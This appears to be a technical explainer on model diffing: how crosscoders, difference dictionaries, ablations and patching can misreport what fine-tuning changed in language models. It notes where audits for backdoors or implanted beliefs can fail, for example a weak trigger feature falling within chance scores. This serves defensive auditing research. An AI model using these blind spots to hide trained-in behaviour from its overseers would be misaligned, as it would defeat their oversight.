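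## How dictionary methods report features as new when they are not

An auditor who has recorded every activation from both models still has to interpret them, usually by training a dictionary. The dictionary's training objective can make the models appear to differ where they don't. Crosscoders are the clearest case because their errors follow directly from their loss function.

### How a crosscoder identifies a new feature

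For each token, a crosscoder reads the activations of both models and combines them into a single list of latent activations, almost all of which are zero. Let fⱼ be the activation of latent j. The crosscoder rebuilds both models' activations from this one list, but with different directions for each model:

base activation ≈ Σ fⱼbⱼ + constant

fine-tuned activation ≈ Σ fⱼtⱼ + constant

Here bⱼ and tⱼ are latent j's directions in the base and fine-tuned models. Since both models share fⱼ, only the directions can show that a latent belongs to one of them, and analysts compare their lengths:

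Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖tⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖tⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)]

Δ is 0 if a latent's length is zero in the fine-tuned model, 0.5 if its lengths in the two models are equal, and 1 if its length is zero in the base model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9 and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. They ask whether a length of zero in the base model means that the base model lacks the feature.

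In the original crosscoder design, it often doesn't. The training loss has three parts:

loss = base error + fine-tuned error + μ Σ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖tⱼ‖)

The last part of the loss is an L1 penalty, which keeps few latents active by penalizing each one in proportion to its strength. The coefficient μ scales this term. The penalty can make a feature that both models share appear to belong to only one.

### Shrinkage turns a weak feature into a missing one

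Suppose a concept adds 0.3 to the base model's activation along some direction and 0.5 to the fine-tuned model's. Let f = 1 whenever the concept is present, let μ = 0.3, and let each error be half the squared distance. The base model's part of the loss is then

½(0.3 − b)² + 0.3b

The slope of this expression is b, so the loss is smallest at b = 0. For the fine-tuned model, the same calculation gives t = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The penalty shortens every direction by 0.3, but never below zero.

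| Strength in base model | Strength in fine-tuned model | Learned lengths (b, t) | Δ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0, 0.2 | 1 | chat-only |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.0, 1.2 | 0.58 | shared |

Fine-tuning strengthened both concepts by 0.2, but the crosscoder reports the weaker one as new. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The models do differ, but only in how strong the concepts are.

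The penalty makes this worse by adding the two lengths separately. If the lengths are 1 and 0.1, deleting the shorter direction lowers their sum by 0.1. An ordinary dictionary trained on both activations stacked into one vector would penalize the combined length, √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, and the same deletion would lower it by only 0.005. Penalizing the lengths separately helps the crosscoder give truly model-specific latents a length of zero in the other model, but it does the same to shared latents that are weak in one model. A histogram of Δ from an L1 crosscoder shows three separate groups (base-only, shared and chat-only), and Minder and colleagues conclude that this separation is an artifact of the loss.

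### Decoupling splits one feature into two

Suppose both models represent a concept with the same direction and strength. Of 100 tokens, 60 activate the concept in both models, 20 only in the base model and 20 only in the fine-tuned model. An accurate dictionary would have three latents, one for each case, but a dictionary with two latents, one for each model, reconstructs the activations equally well.

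| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 charge, before multiplying by μ | 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 80 + 80 = 160 |
| Number of times a latent is active | 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 | 80 + 80 = 160 |

Both versions have the same L1 loss, and the two-latent version leaves a slot free for something else. In this case, called latent decoupling, an analyst would find a chat-only latent even though the base model has the same concept on 60 of the 80 tokens where that latent fires. If the models had used the concept on exactly the same tokens, one shared latent and two separate ones would still have the same L1 loss, and the reported difference would be entirely spurious.

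A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, removes much of the problem. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k strongest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalize the length of a direction, so it doesn't push a short base direction to zero. It also limits how many latents can be active, which favours the three-latent solution because it needs 100 activations instead of 160.

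### Latent scaling checks the verdict

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to test a chat-only latent without relying on its base direction. They take the latent's fine-tuned direction t and find the multiple of it that best explains a set of activations yᵢ:

minimise Σ ‖βfᵢt − yᵢ‖² over β

Expanding the square gives β²‖t‖²Σfᵢ² − 2βΣfᵢ(t · yᵢ) plus a constant. Setting the slope to zero gives

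β = Σfᵢ(t · yᵢ) / (‖t‖²Σfᵢ²)

They calculate β once with the base model's activations and once with the fine-tuned model's, then divide the base value by the fine-tuned value. This ratio, ν, is near 0 for a feature that only the fine-tuned model has and near 1 for one that both have equally. The base value alone would be misleading, because a new feature's direction can overlap with those of older features, which raises the base value above zero.

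In the shrinkage example, β is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for the base model and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the fine-tuned model, so ν = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, the true ratio of the strengths. In the decoupling example, β is the share of the latent's active tokens on which a model has the concept, so ν = 0.75/1 = 0.75.

Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation with two other targets to find out which artifact is responsible. The error ratio uses the part of each activation that the other latents do not reconstruct, and the reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's own reconstruction. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's error, whereas under decoupling the concept is in the base model's reconstruction because another latent represents it.

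| Case | ν | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinkage example | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Decoupling example | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Equally shared feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cut-offs were chosen by judgement, and a decoupled concept that the base model had on 45% of the same tokens would still be accepted.

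### Most of the new features in Gemma were not new

Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with its chat version. They trained both kinds of crosscoder on a middle layer, with 73,728 latents of which about 100 were active at a time. In the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 latents appeared to be chat-only, but most failed the two cut-offs. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 134 did, and most passed.

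They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as false if its latent-scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: listed as new | L1: false | BatchTopK: listed as new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and its chat version | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B and its chat version | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
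| Gemma chat model and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none listed |
| Reasoning model and a version with further training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none listed |

BatchTopK made no false reports about the narrower fine-tunes in the last two rows, but only because it made no reports at all. When Minder and colleagues searched the medical BatchTopK crosscoder using latent scaling instead of lengths, 13 latents scored below 0.2, so the length test had probably missed something. On the Gemma chat model, the same search found 301 such latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder and 13 in the L1 one. BatchTopK therefore gives fewer false features and more plausible ones, but an auditor needs latent scaling to find the plausible ones.

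The percentages also depend on latent scaling being right, since no one knows which features in Gemma are new. Other evidence supports latent scaling. The L1 latents with the worst ratios were also the hardest for an automated system to interpret, which may explain some of the latents that Lindsey and colleagues could not interpret in their Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder. In causal tests, length identified the influential latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 one.

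Minder and colleagues also searched the L1 crosscoder directly for split features and found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). These pairs account for only 3.4% of the chat-only latents. If decoupling is as common as the reconstruction ratios suggest, the base model's copy of a concept must usually be spread over several latents, so a search for matching pairs won't find it.

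The number of latents listed as chat-only depends on the dictionary and the text as well as on the models. Another group trained an L1 crosscoder on the same layer of the same two models, and only 265 of its 16,384 latents were listed as chat-only. That crosscoder was smaller, and its training text lacked the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on those markers.

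### Old features in new directions or new contexts

Even a latent that passes all these tests may not be new. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and that current dictionary methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one. Suppose a feature fires on the same tokens at the same strength in both models, but its direction has rotated by 80°. The fine-tuned direction then explains only cos 80° ≈ 0.17 of the feature in the base model, so ν is about 0.17 and the feature looks new.

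A crosscoder could represent this feature correctly, since a latent's two directions don't have to match. BatchTopK favors this, because one shared latent uses less of the activation limit than two separate ones. In Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of the shared latents had closely matching directions in the two models, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. This may mean that the BatchTopK crosscoder was pairing some rotated features. But the training objective doesn't guarantee the pairing. Barez and colleagues recommend treating every apparently exclusive feature as a hypothesis until someone has validated it.

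Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that now fires on different text. For example, a base model might represent "an apology is due" when it reads complaints to a shop, and the chat model might use the same direction when it reads a harmful request. Latent scaling uses only tokens where the latent fires. If the latent fires only on harmful requests, the direction is absent from the base model's activations on those tokens, so ν is zero even though the base model already had the direction.

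This seems to happen in practice. About 60% of the 109 matching pairs fired mostly in different contexts, so the two models represented those concepts in the same way but used them on different text. Such a difference is real and may matter, but the concept isn't new. One easy check is to measure how strongly the base model's activations point along the latent's direction across a much wider range of text. A strong response on any of that text would be a reason to doubt that the feature is new.

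### Reserving latents for differences

BatchTopK is also biased towards shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it chooses a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over a latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in only one model. When they gave each model its own limit on active latents, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more features passed their tests.

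*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* tries a stronger remedy, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. It divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. A latent assigned to A can't read B's activations or help reconstruct them, so B's reconstruction error never pushes that latent to become shared.

The paper tests this on synthetic data, where the right answer is known. The data contain 2,048 concepts, each a random direction. The two models share most of them, but 2.5% belong only to model A and another 2.5% only to model B, so 102 concepts are exclusive to one model. For each of 800 million data points, a few concepts become active. Some are more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Model A's activation is the sum of its active concepts. Model B's is built the same way and then put through a random affine transformation,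 so the two models don't share coordinates.

Over five training runs, the dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably usual with real models. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the dedicated crosscoder.

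It usually produced more false positives too. Some were shared concepts that it had assigned to one model, and others were latents that matched no concept. Even a low error rate matters because shared concepts far outnumber those unique to model A. If a method wrongly assigned just 2% of the 1,946 shared concepts to model A, it would add about 39 false entries to a list that could contain at most 51 true ones.

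The design causes some of these errors. The researcher decides how many latents to reserve before training starts, and training will use many of them whether or not the models differ that much. Reserving 5% of a dictionary with 131,072 latents, as in the paper's comparison of Llama and Qwen, sets aside about 6,550. The design forces these latents to have zero length in the other model, so the length test no longer provides any evidence.

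The paper therefore uses a separate exclusivity score for real models. It translates a latent's direction from one model to the other with a linear map trained on their activations. It then steers each model with its own version of the direction, and a language model rates how similar the effects are, giving the top score of 5 if they are completely different. The dedicated crosscoder's exclusive latents scored 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's. This is useful evidence, but a poor translation would also produce a high score. The paper reports that most of the latents it labels exclusive don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and that in preliminary tests the method could work poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.

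Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, redesigned the method for narrow fine-tuning, where the important change may be so rare and so small that it hardly affects the reconstruction error. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for latents that are not shared and add a term to the loss:

‖(fine-tuned activation − base activation) − Σ fⱼ(tⱼ − bⱼ)‖²

The sum covers only the non-shared latents, so shared ones can't account for the difference. Part of the training text is responses the two models wrote to ordinary prompts, because their answers should differ most where fine-tuning had an effect. In ten model organisms with known changes, including implanted false beliefs and a hidden preference, the method found latents that could strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour. The method can therefore find a real change, but these tests don't measure how much it would report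 if there were nothing to find.

### Training a dictionary on the difference

A simpler approach is to subtract the base activation from the fine-tuned one and train an ordinary dictionary on the difference. Dumas and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. A feature with the same direction and strength in both models cancels in the subtraction, which removes the need to identify it as shared. The method found far more chat-specific latents than the BatchTopK crosscoder and recovered 88% of the gap between the models' outputs, compared with 60% for the crosscoder.

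Subtracting activations avoids false claims of novelty mainly by discarding information about whether the base model already had a concept. A concept that rises from 0.3 in the base model to 0.5 in the fine-tuned model and one that rises from 0 to 0.2 both leave a difference of 0.2. Latent scaling can distinguish them if the analyst has kept the original activations, because the base-to-fine-tuned ratio ν is 0.6 for the first and 0 for the second.

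The score ν might also detect rotation. Suppose a feature's direction turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The difference is (−1, 1), which points partly away from the base direction, so β is −½ for the base model and ½ for the fine-tuned one. ν is then −1, while a new feature would give 0. This calculation covers only one isolated feature, and overlap with other features would make the score less clear in a real model.

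### Different training runs find different features

A trained dictionary depends on the random weights it started from. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders. It is most harmful when an analyst trains a separate dictionary for each model and looks for latents in one that have no match in the other. If two dictionaries trained on the same model shared only 80% of their latents, the analyst would count the other 20% as changed, even though the model was the same. Training one dictionary on both models avoids this error, as does starting the second dictionary from the first one's weights, which is how stage-wise diffing works.

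Even with joint training, the list of differences can change between runs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports training a Llama and Qwen crosscoder with three random seeds. The broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs. The American exceptionalism feature and each of the narrower features about Chinese politics appeared in two of the three.

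A feature that appears in only some runs may still be real. Steering with the American exceptionalism feature clearly changed Llama's answers, so the run without it had missed something real. If each run has a two-in-three chance of finding a feature, three independent runs will all miss it only about 4% of the time. An auditor who kept only the features found in all three runs would get a more reliable list, but would lose a feature like this one about 70% of the time.

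### What the tool reports when nothing important changed

None of these methods has a natural threshold above which a score matters. Kassem and colleagues, for example, rank the non-shared latents by relative length and examine the top three, but two models with no meaningful difference would also produce a top three. Running the whole procedure on such a pair as a null comparison would show what scores to expect by chance.

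Comparing a model with an exact copy of itself is too easy a test. Minder and colleagues start each latent with the same weights for both models. If the models are also identical, every training step changes each latent's two directions by the same amount, so their lengths stay equal and every latent gets a Δ of exactly 0.5. Even an L1 crosscoder, the design most prone to shrinkage and decoupling, would pass, because those artifacts need some small asymmetry to start. The extra term in Delta-Crosscoder makes the test easier still, since two identical models have an activation difference of zero on the same text and the term then pushes each latent's two directions to match.

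A harder null would compare two models fine-tuned from the same base on the same harmless data, with only the random seed changed. Their activations would differ slightly almost everywhere, which is the condition that produces false reports, but both models would have been taught the same things. If the crosscoder listed 30 latents as exclusive to one of them, a list of 35 from comparing a suspect model with a harmless one would be little evidence of a real difference, while a list of 300 would need an explanation beyond chance. The analyst could also use the highest score in the null as a threshold for individual latents.

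Some latents flagged as new in the null comparison, which uses harmless fine-tunes, would be artifacts, and others would reflect real accidents of training. The comparison can't separate the two, but neither would be evidence that someone had trained the model to do something unusual. The harmless fine-tunes would need to resemble the suspect one in length and type of training, or the threshold would be wrong.

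Each additional comparison takes a moderate amount of compute for a small model. Minder and colleagues' estimates for Gemma 2 2B add up to about 32 GPU-hours per comparison (16 to collect activations from the two models, 10 to train the crosscoder and 6 for latent scaling), not counting the fine-tuning. One null comparison probably isn't enough, because dictionaries vary between runs. A latent below the threshold could still matter, since a backdoor may need only one weak feature that fires on a rare trigger, and that feature's score could easily fall within the range that chance produces.

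## Redundant components that hide the effect of a change

After finding a component that fine-tuning changed, an auditor can remove it and see whether the output changes. If the output stays the same, the component could still matter, because another component may produce the same result without it.

### Two routes to the same output

In this example, a model has two components, A and B, and outputs the larger of their two values. The table compares a version where only A works with one where both work.

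| Model | A | B | Output | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One route | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Two routes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the two-route model, removing either component leaves the output at 5, while removing both lowers it to 0. An auditor who removed one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither has any effect.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when two or more causes produce it together and any one of them would have been enough. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains this with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other, so checking whether it would have broken anyway identifies neither rock as a cause. In preemption, a related case, Suzy's rock gets there first and Billy's would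 have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Preemption is easier to detect in a neural network, because once researchers have found the first cause, they can remove it and see what takes over. With overdetermination, removing one cause at a time doesn't reveal any of them.

Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Contributions usually add up, so removing one has at least some effect, but a poor choice of measurement can hide it. Suppose components A and B each add 4 to the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no", the only two possible answers. The probability of "yes" is 0.9997 with both components, 0.982 with one and 0.5 with neither, so removing the first component seems to do almost nothing. The logit gap falls from 8 to 4 to 0, which shows that the two components contribute equally.

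### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

The total effect of removing a component is the change in the output when all later components respond as they normally would. The direct effect is the change when those later components keep the values they had before the removal. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

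self-repair = total effect − direct effect

For example, if an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, the direct effect of removing it is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The name is slightly misleading, because the same gap can appear when nothing has been repaired. Suppose component C adds 1 to a logit, but removing C lowers the logit by only 0.3. A later component D might be a counterweight that subtracts 0.7 only while C is active, or a backup that adds 0.7 only when C is gone.

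| Components present | Logit if D is a counterweight | Logit if D is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.3 | 1 |
| D only | 0 | 0.7 |
| C only | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Self-repair is 0.7 in both columns, but only the backup hides the loss of C. With a counterweight, C and D together contributed 0.3 before the loss and contribute nothing after it.

### Measurements of self-repair

The best-known backups come from the task described earlier, where a model should finish a sentence with "Mary" rather than the repeated name "John". In GPT-2 small, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, reported this gap and found three name-mover heads that copy the right name to the output.

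When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three heads at once, the gap fell by only 5%. Other heads now had a direct effect on the answer, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the knockout, four of these closely resembled ordinary name movers, but the others behaved differently. For example, two copied both names equally.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had taught the model to cope with missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, which they found in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without it. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on a different prompt, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

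Removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Some late MLP (feed-forward) layers, which had been lowering the logit of the model's preferred answer, then lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text instead of a single task. They removed individual heads from Pythia-1B while running it on a million tokens of its training data, and repeated the experiment on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the head's lost contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

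Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified:

total effect = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the total effect is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the direct effect, even though no later component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

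They give no comparable total for later neurons, because it would depend too much on the details of the experiment. But a few neurons can clearly contribute a lot to the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Such neurons often counteracted the head's effect, and did so less when the head was removed. The neurons involved also differed from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

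### Opposition that exists before anything is removed

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that counterweights explain self-repair in general. They tested Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on judging whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons in steps between their value on a true statement and their value on a matching false one. At each step they measured the contributions of later neurons and other directions. Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those contributed more to the right verdict as the core neurons' signal weakened.

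The responses were nearly linear, and lines fitted to three settings predicted the results at two intermediate settings fairly well. If a component switched on only once the signal had mostly gone, its response would instead stay flat until that point and then rise. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the two percentages measure shares of different things and replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

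Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar opposition without removing any components. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, the contributions of adjacent layers partly cancelled each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. The pattern develops during pretraining. It is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backups Wang and colleagues found there.

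GPT-2's backup heads respond gradually, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reduced the output of the name movers in steps and measured how much further the logit gap fell when a backup head was also removed. The extra drop was 0.047 with the name movers intact, 0.076 with them at half strength and 0.104 with them removed. Removing random heads produced no such increase.

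A gradual response doesn't rule out real redundancy. A backup could contribute nothing while the main component is at full strength, then take over in proportion to how much the main component weakens, and this would also produce a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues therefore have good evidence about how later components respond, but an auditor still has to check how much of the behaviour survives. Their main evidence also comes from one task with a one-word answer, and they selected directions linked to words about truth and falsity.

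### When fine-tuning adds a second route

Fine-tuning can turn the one-route model in the first table into the two-route model. B is new, but removing it leaves the output at 5, so it looks inert in a removal test. On an input where A gives only 2, the output would be 2 before fine-tuning and 5 afterwards. The difference is dormant if inputs like this one matter but the auditor tests only inputs where A gives 5.

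B can also matter to a developer who wants to remove the behaviour. Disabling A removes it from the base model but not from the fine-tuned one, where B still produces it. If A and B both led to instructions for making a weapon, and an audit had dismissed B, a safety edit tested on the base model would fail after fine-tuning.

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) observed that fine-tuning GPT-2 small on the name task added parallel routes. After three passes through the data, the average logit gap was 11.56, more than three times what Wang and colleagues had measured in the original model. Several more heads took on jobs that other heads already did. Head 10 of layer 10, formerly a backup, became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

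These new routes were only partly redundant. The components outside the original circuit added 2.2 to the gap, and the rest came mostly from old heads that had become stronger. But fine-tuning also strengthened the heads that push against the correct name. Previous research had linked these heads to self-repair, so removing a single new head could understate its direct contribution.

### When fine-tuning damages a component that others cover

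Fine-tuning can also change the two-route model into the one-route model by destroying B. The two models give the same outputs, but the fine-tuned model now depends entirely on A. If a developer later pruned A to save compute, the base model would still output 5, but the fine-tuned model would output 0.

There is little direct evidence that fine-tuning causes hidden damage like this. When Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on sentences that ended with a random name, the damage showed in the outputs. After three passes over the data, "Mary" had a logit of 21.70 on a test prompt, barely above the 21.40 for "Elizabeth", a name that wasn't in the prompt.

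The knockout by Wang and colleagues shows that damage can be hidden. If fine-tuning had disabled the three name movers in the same way, an ordinary test would have shown only a 5% drop. The model would also have become more fragile, since *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that losing a backup did more than twice as much damage once the name movers were gone.

Harder inputs might expose such damage without any pruning. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name, so that both names appeared twice. The intact model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A model with fewer working heads would probably have an even smaller margin between the two names on prompts like these.

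An auditor can check for both cases with little compute by removing the same component from both models and comparing how much each model's output drops. In the first table, removing A lowers the output to 0 in one model and leaves it at 5 in the other, although both models had the same output before the removal.

### Removing components together

This check works only if the auditor already suspects A. Otherwise, the thorough approach is to remove components in combination, which is called joint ablation. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Larger combinations quickly become too numerous to test exhaustively.

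Wang and colleagues checked whether their 26-head circuit was complete by removing the same subset of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the performance of what remained. A large difference would mean that the full model had redundant parts that the circuit lacked. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tried random subsets, whole groups of similar heads, and a greedy search that added one head at a time. Random subsets and groups revealed only small differences, but the greedy search found a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit gap. Joint ablations can therefore miss important redundancy if the auditor doesn't actively search for it.

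In model diffing, the auditor can start by removing the components that changed, then also remove any that become more active as a result. Removing many components at once can break a model for unrelated reasons, so the auditor should compare the result with that of removing the same number of random components.

An auditor can often use less computation by starting with all of the relevant signals removed and restoring one at a time, instead of removing components from an intact model. In the two-route model, restoring either A or B raises the output from 0 to 5, so two tests find both routes. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that restoration finds all the parts when any one of them is enough, but can miss parts when several are needed together. For example, if the output were the smaller of A and B, restoring just one would leave it at 0, while removing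 either from the intact model would lower it from 5 to 0. Doing both tests takes only two runs per component.

### Stopping later components from responding

Another remedy is to freeze later components at their original values, so that no backup can respond. This measures a component's direct effect, and would have shown immediately that the name movers contribute to the answer. But it hides any effect a component has through later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, so an auditor who froze everything else would dismiss them. Freezing also exaggerates the importance of a component whose effect others normally cancel. If the only concern is normalisation, the auditor can freeze just its divisor.

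Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, is more selective because it changes a component's output only along chosen paths. They used it to change a head's direct contribution to the model's output while keeping the other heads' outputs fixed, and to test how earlier heads influence the name movers' queries. Choosing the paths is hard because there are so many. Even if each of GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP layers counts as a single unit that a path can pass through or skip, there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, paths from input to output.

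### Removing a signal without adding another

The result also depends on the value an auditor substitutes for a component's output. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 4, would be neutral. Zero is four units below it, while the activation on the false statement is only one unit below. Setting the neuron to zero therefore sends an exaggerated signal for "false", and later components respond to that signal as well as to the loss of the original one.

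Replacing the activation with its average is usually better, but Ahmad and colleagues show that it is neutral only on average. If the same neuron has values of 4.6 and 4.4 on another pair of statements, the overall average of 4 is again well on the "false" side. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, which kept the grammar and removed the information about which name was repeated. Such carefully matched inputs are easy to write for one narrow task but not for an open-ended audit. Using the activation from another randomly chosen prompt takes less preparation, but the results are noisy, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts.

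Rushing and Nanda object more generally that ablation can put a model in a state that no input would produce. Training never prepared the model for such states, so some apparent self-repair may be an accident with no role in normal operation. Their normalisation result supports this, especially for zero ablation. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, zero ablation shrank the normalisation divisor every time, while replacing the head's output with activations from other text shrank it about 91% of the time.

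The objection can't explain all self-repair, since Ahmad and colleagues found the same responses while keeping the core neurons within their natural range. But it does mean that a zero ablation with no visible effect is weak evidence that a component does nothing. In model diffing, an obvious alternative to zero is the base model's activation on the same input, because substituting it removes only what fine-tuning changed. Later components in the fine-tuned model can still compensate for this substitution.

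## Testing a difference by moving it between the two models

Replacing a fine-tuned model's activation with the base model's tests whether the fine-tuned model needs the difference between them for some behaviour. Copying the fine-tuned activation into the base model tests whether that difference is enough to produce the behaviour without the other changes from fine-tuning. Researchers have run one or both tests with attention heads, weights, dictionary latents and single directions.

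### Reading the two results together

Suppose the fine-tuned model has a behaviour that the base model lacks, and an auditor suspects that one internal difference causes it.

| Insert it into the base model | Remove it from the fine-tuned model | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour appears | Behaviour disappears | The difference causes the behaviour on these inputs |
| Behaviour appears | Behaviour stays | The difference is enough, but the fine-tuned model has another route |
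| Nothing changes | Behaviour disappears | The fine-tuned model needs the difference, which works only alongside other changes |
| Nothing changes | Behaviour stays | The difference has no visible effect here, so it may be spurious, inert or dormant |

The two middle rows follow from the limits, described earlier, of removing and restoring components. Removing a change has no effect if it has a backup, and neither does inserting a change alone if it works only with others.

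A change in the last row can still contribute to the behaviour. Suppose changes P and Q together produce the behaviour, and a third change, R, produces it on its own. Inserting P alone into the base model doesn't produce the behaviour because Q is missing, and removing P from the fine-tuned model doesn't stop it because R is still there.

The auditor also has to check that the output moved towards the other model's output, not just that it moved. A simple measure is

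gap closed = 1 − (distance from patched model to donor) / (distance from unpatched model to donor)

The donor is the model that supplies the activation, and the distance can be the KL divergence between the outputs. A value of 1 means the patched model reproduces the donor's output, and a negative value means the patch moved the model's output further from the donor's.

In the earlier pair of ReLU networks with swapped and rescaled neurons, both networks output 24. A patch lowered the output to 0, but there was no difference in output for the patch to remove.

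### Copying attention heads into the base model

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used insertion to find out why training on arithmetic makes a model better at tracking objects. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes (the apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q and so on), then ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple".

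They first found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that perform this task. Some heads detect and pass on the position of the right object in the text, and others use that position to fetch the object. To see whether fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B use the same heads, they kept those 72 and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
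|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, small added matrices only | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The original heads account for most, but not all, of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models separately, they found 175 heads in each, which roughly included the original 72. The additional heads performed the same functions as the original ones.

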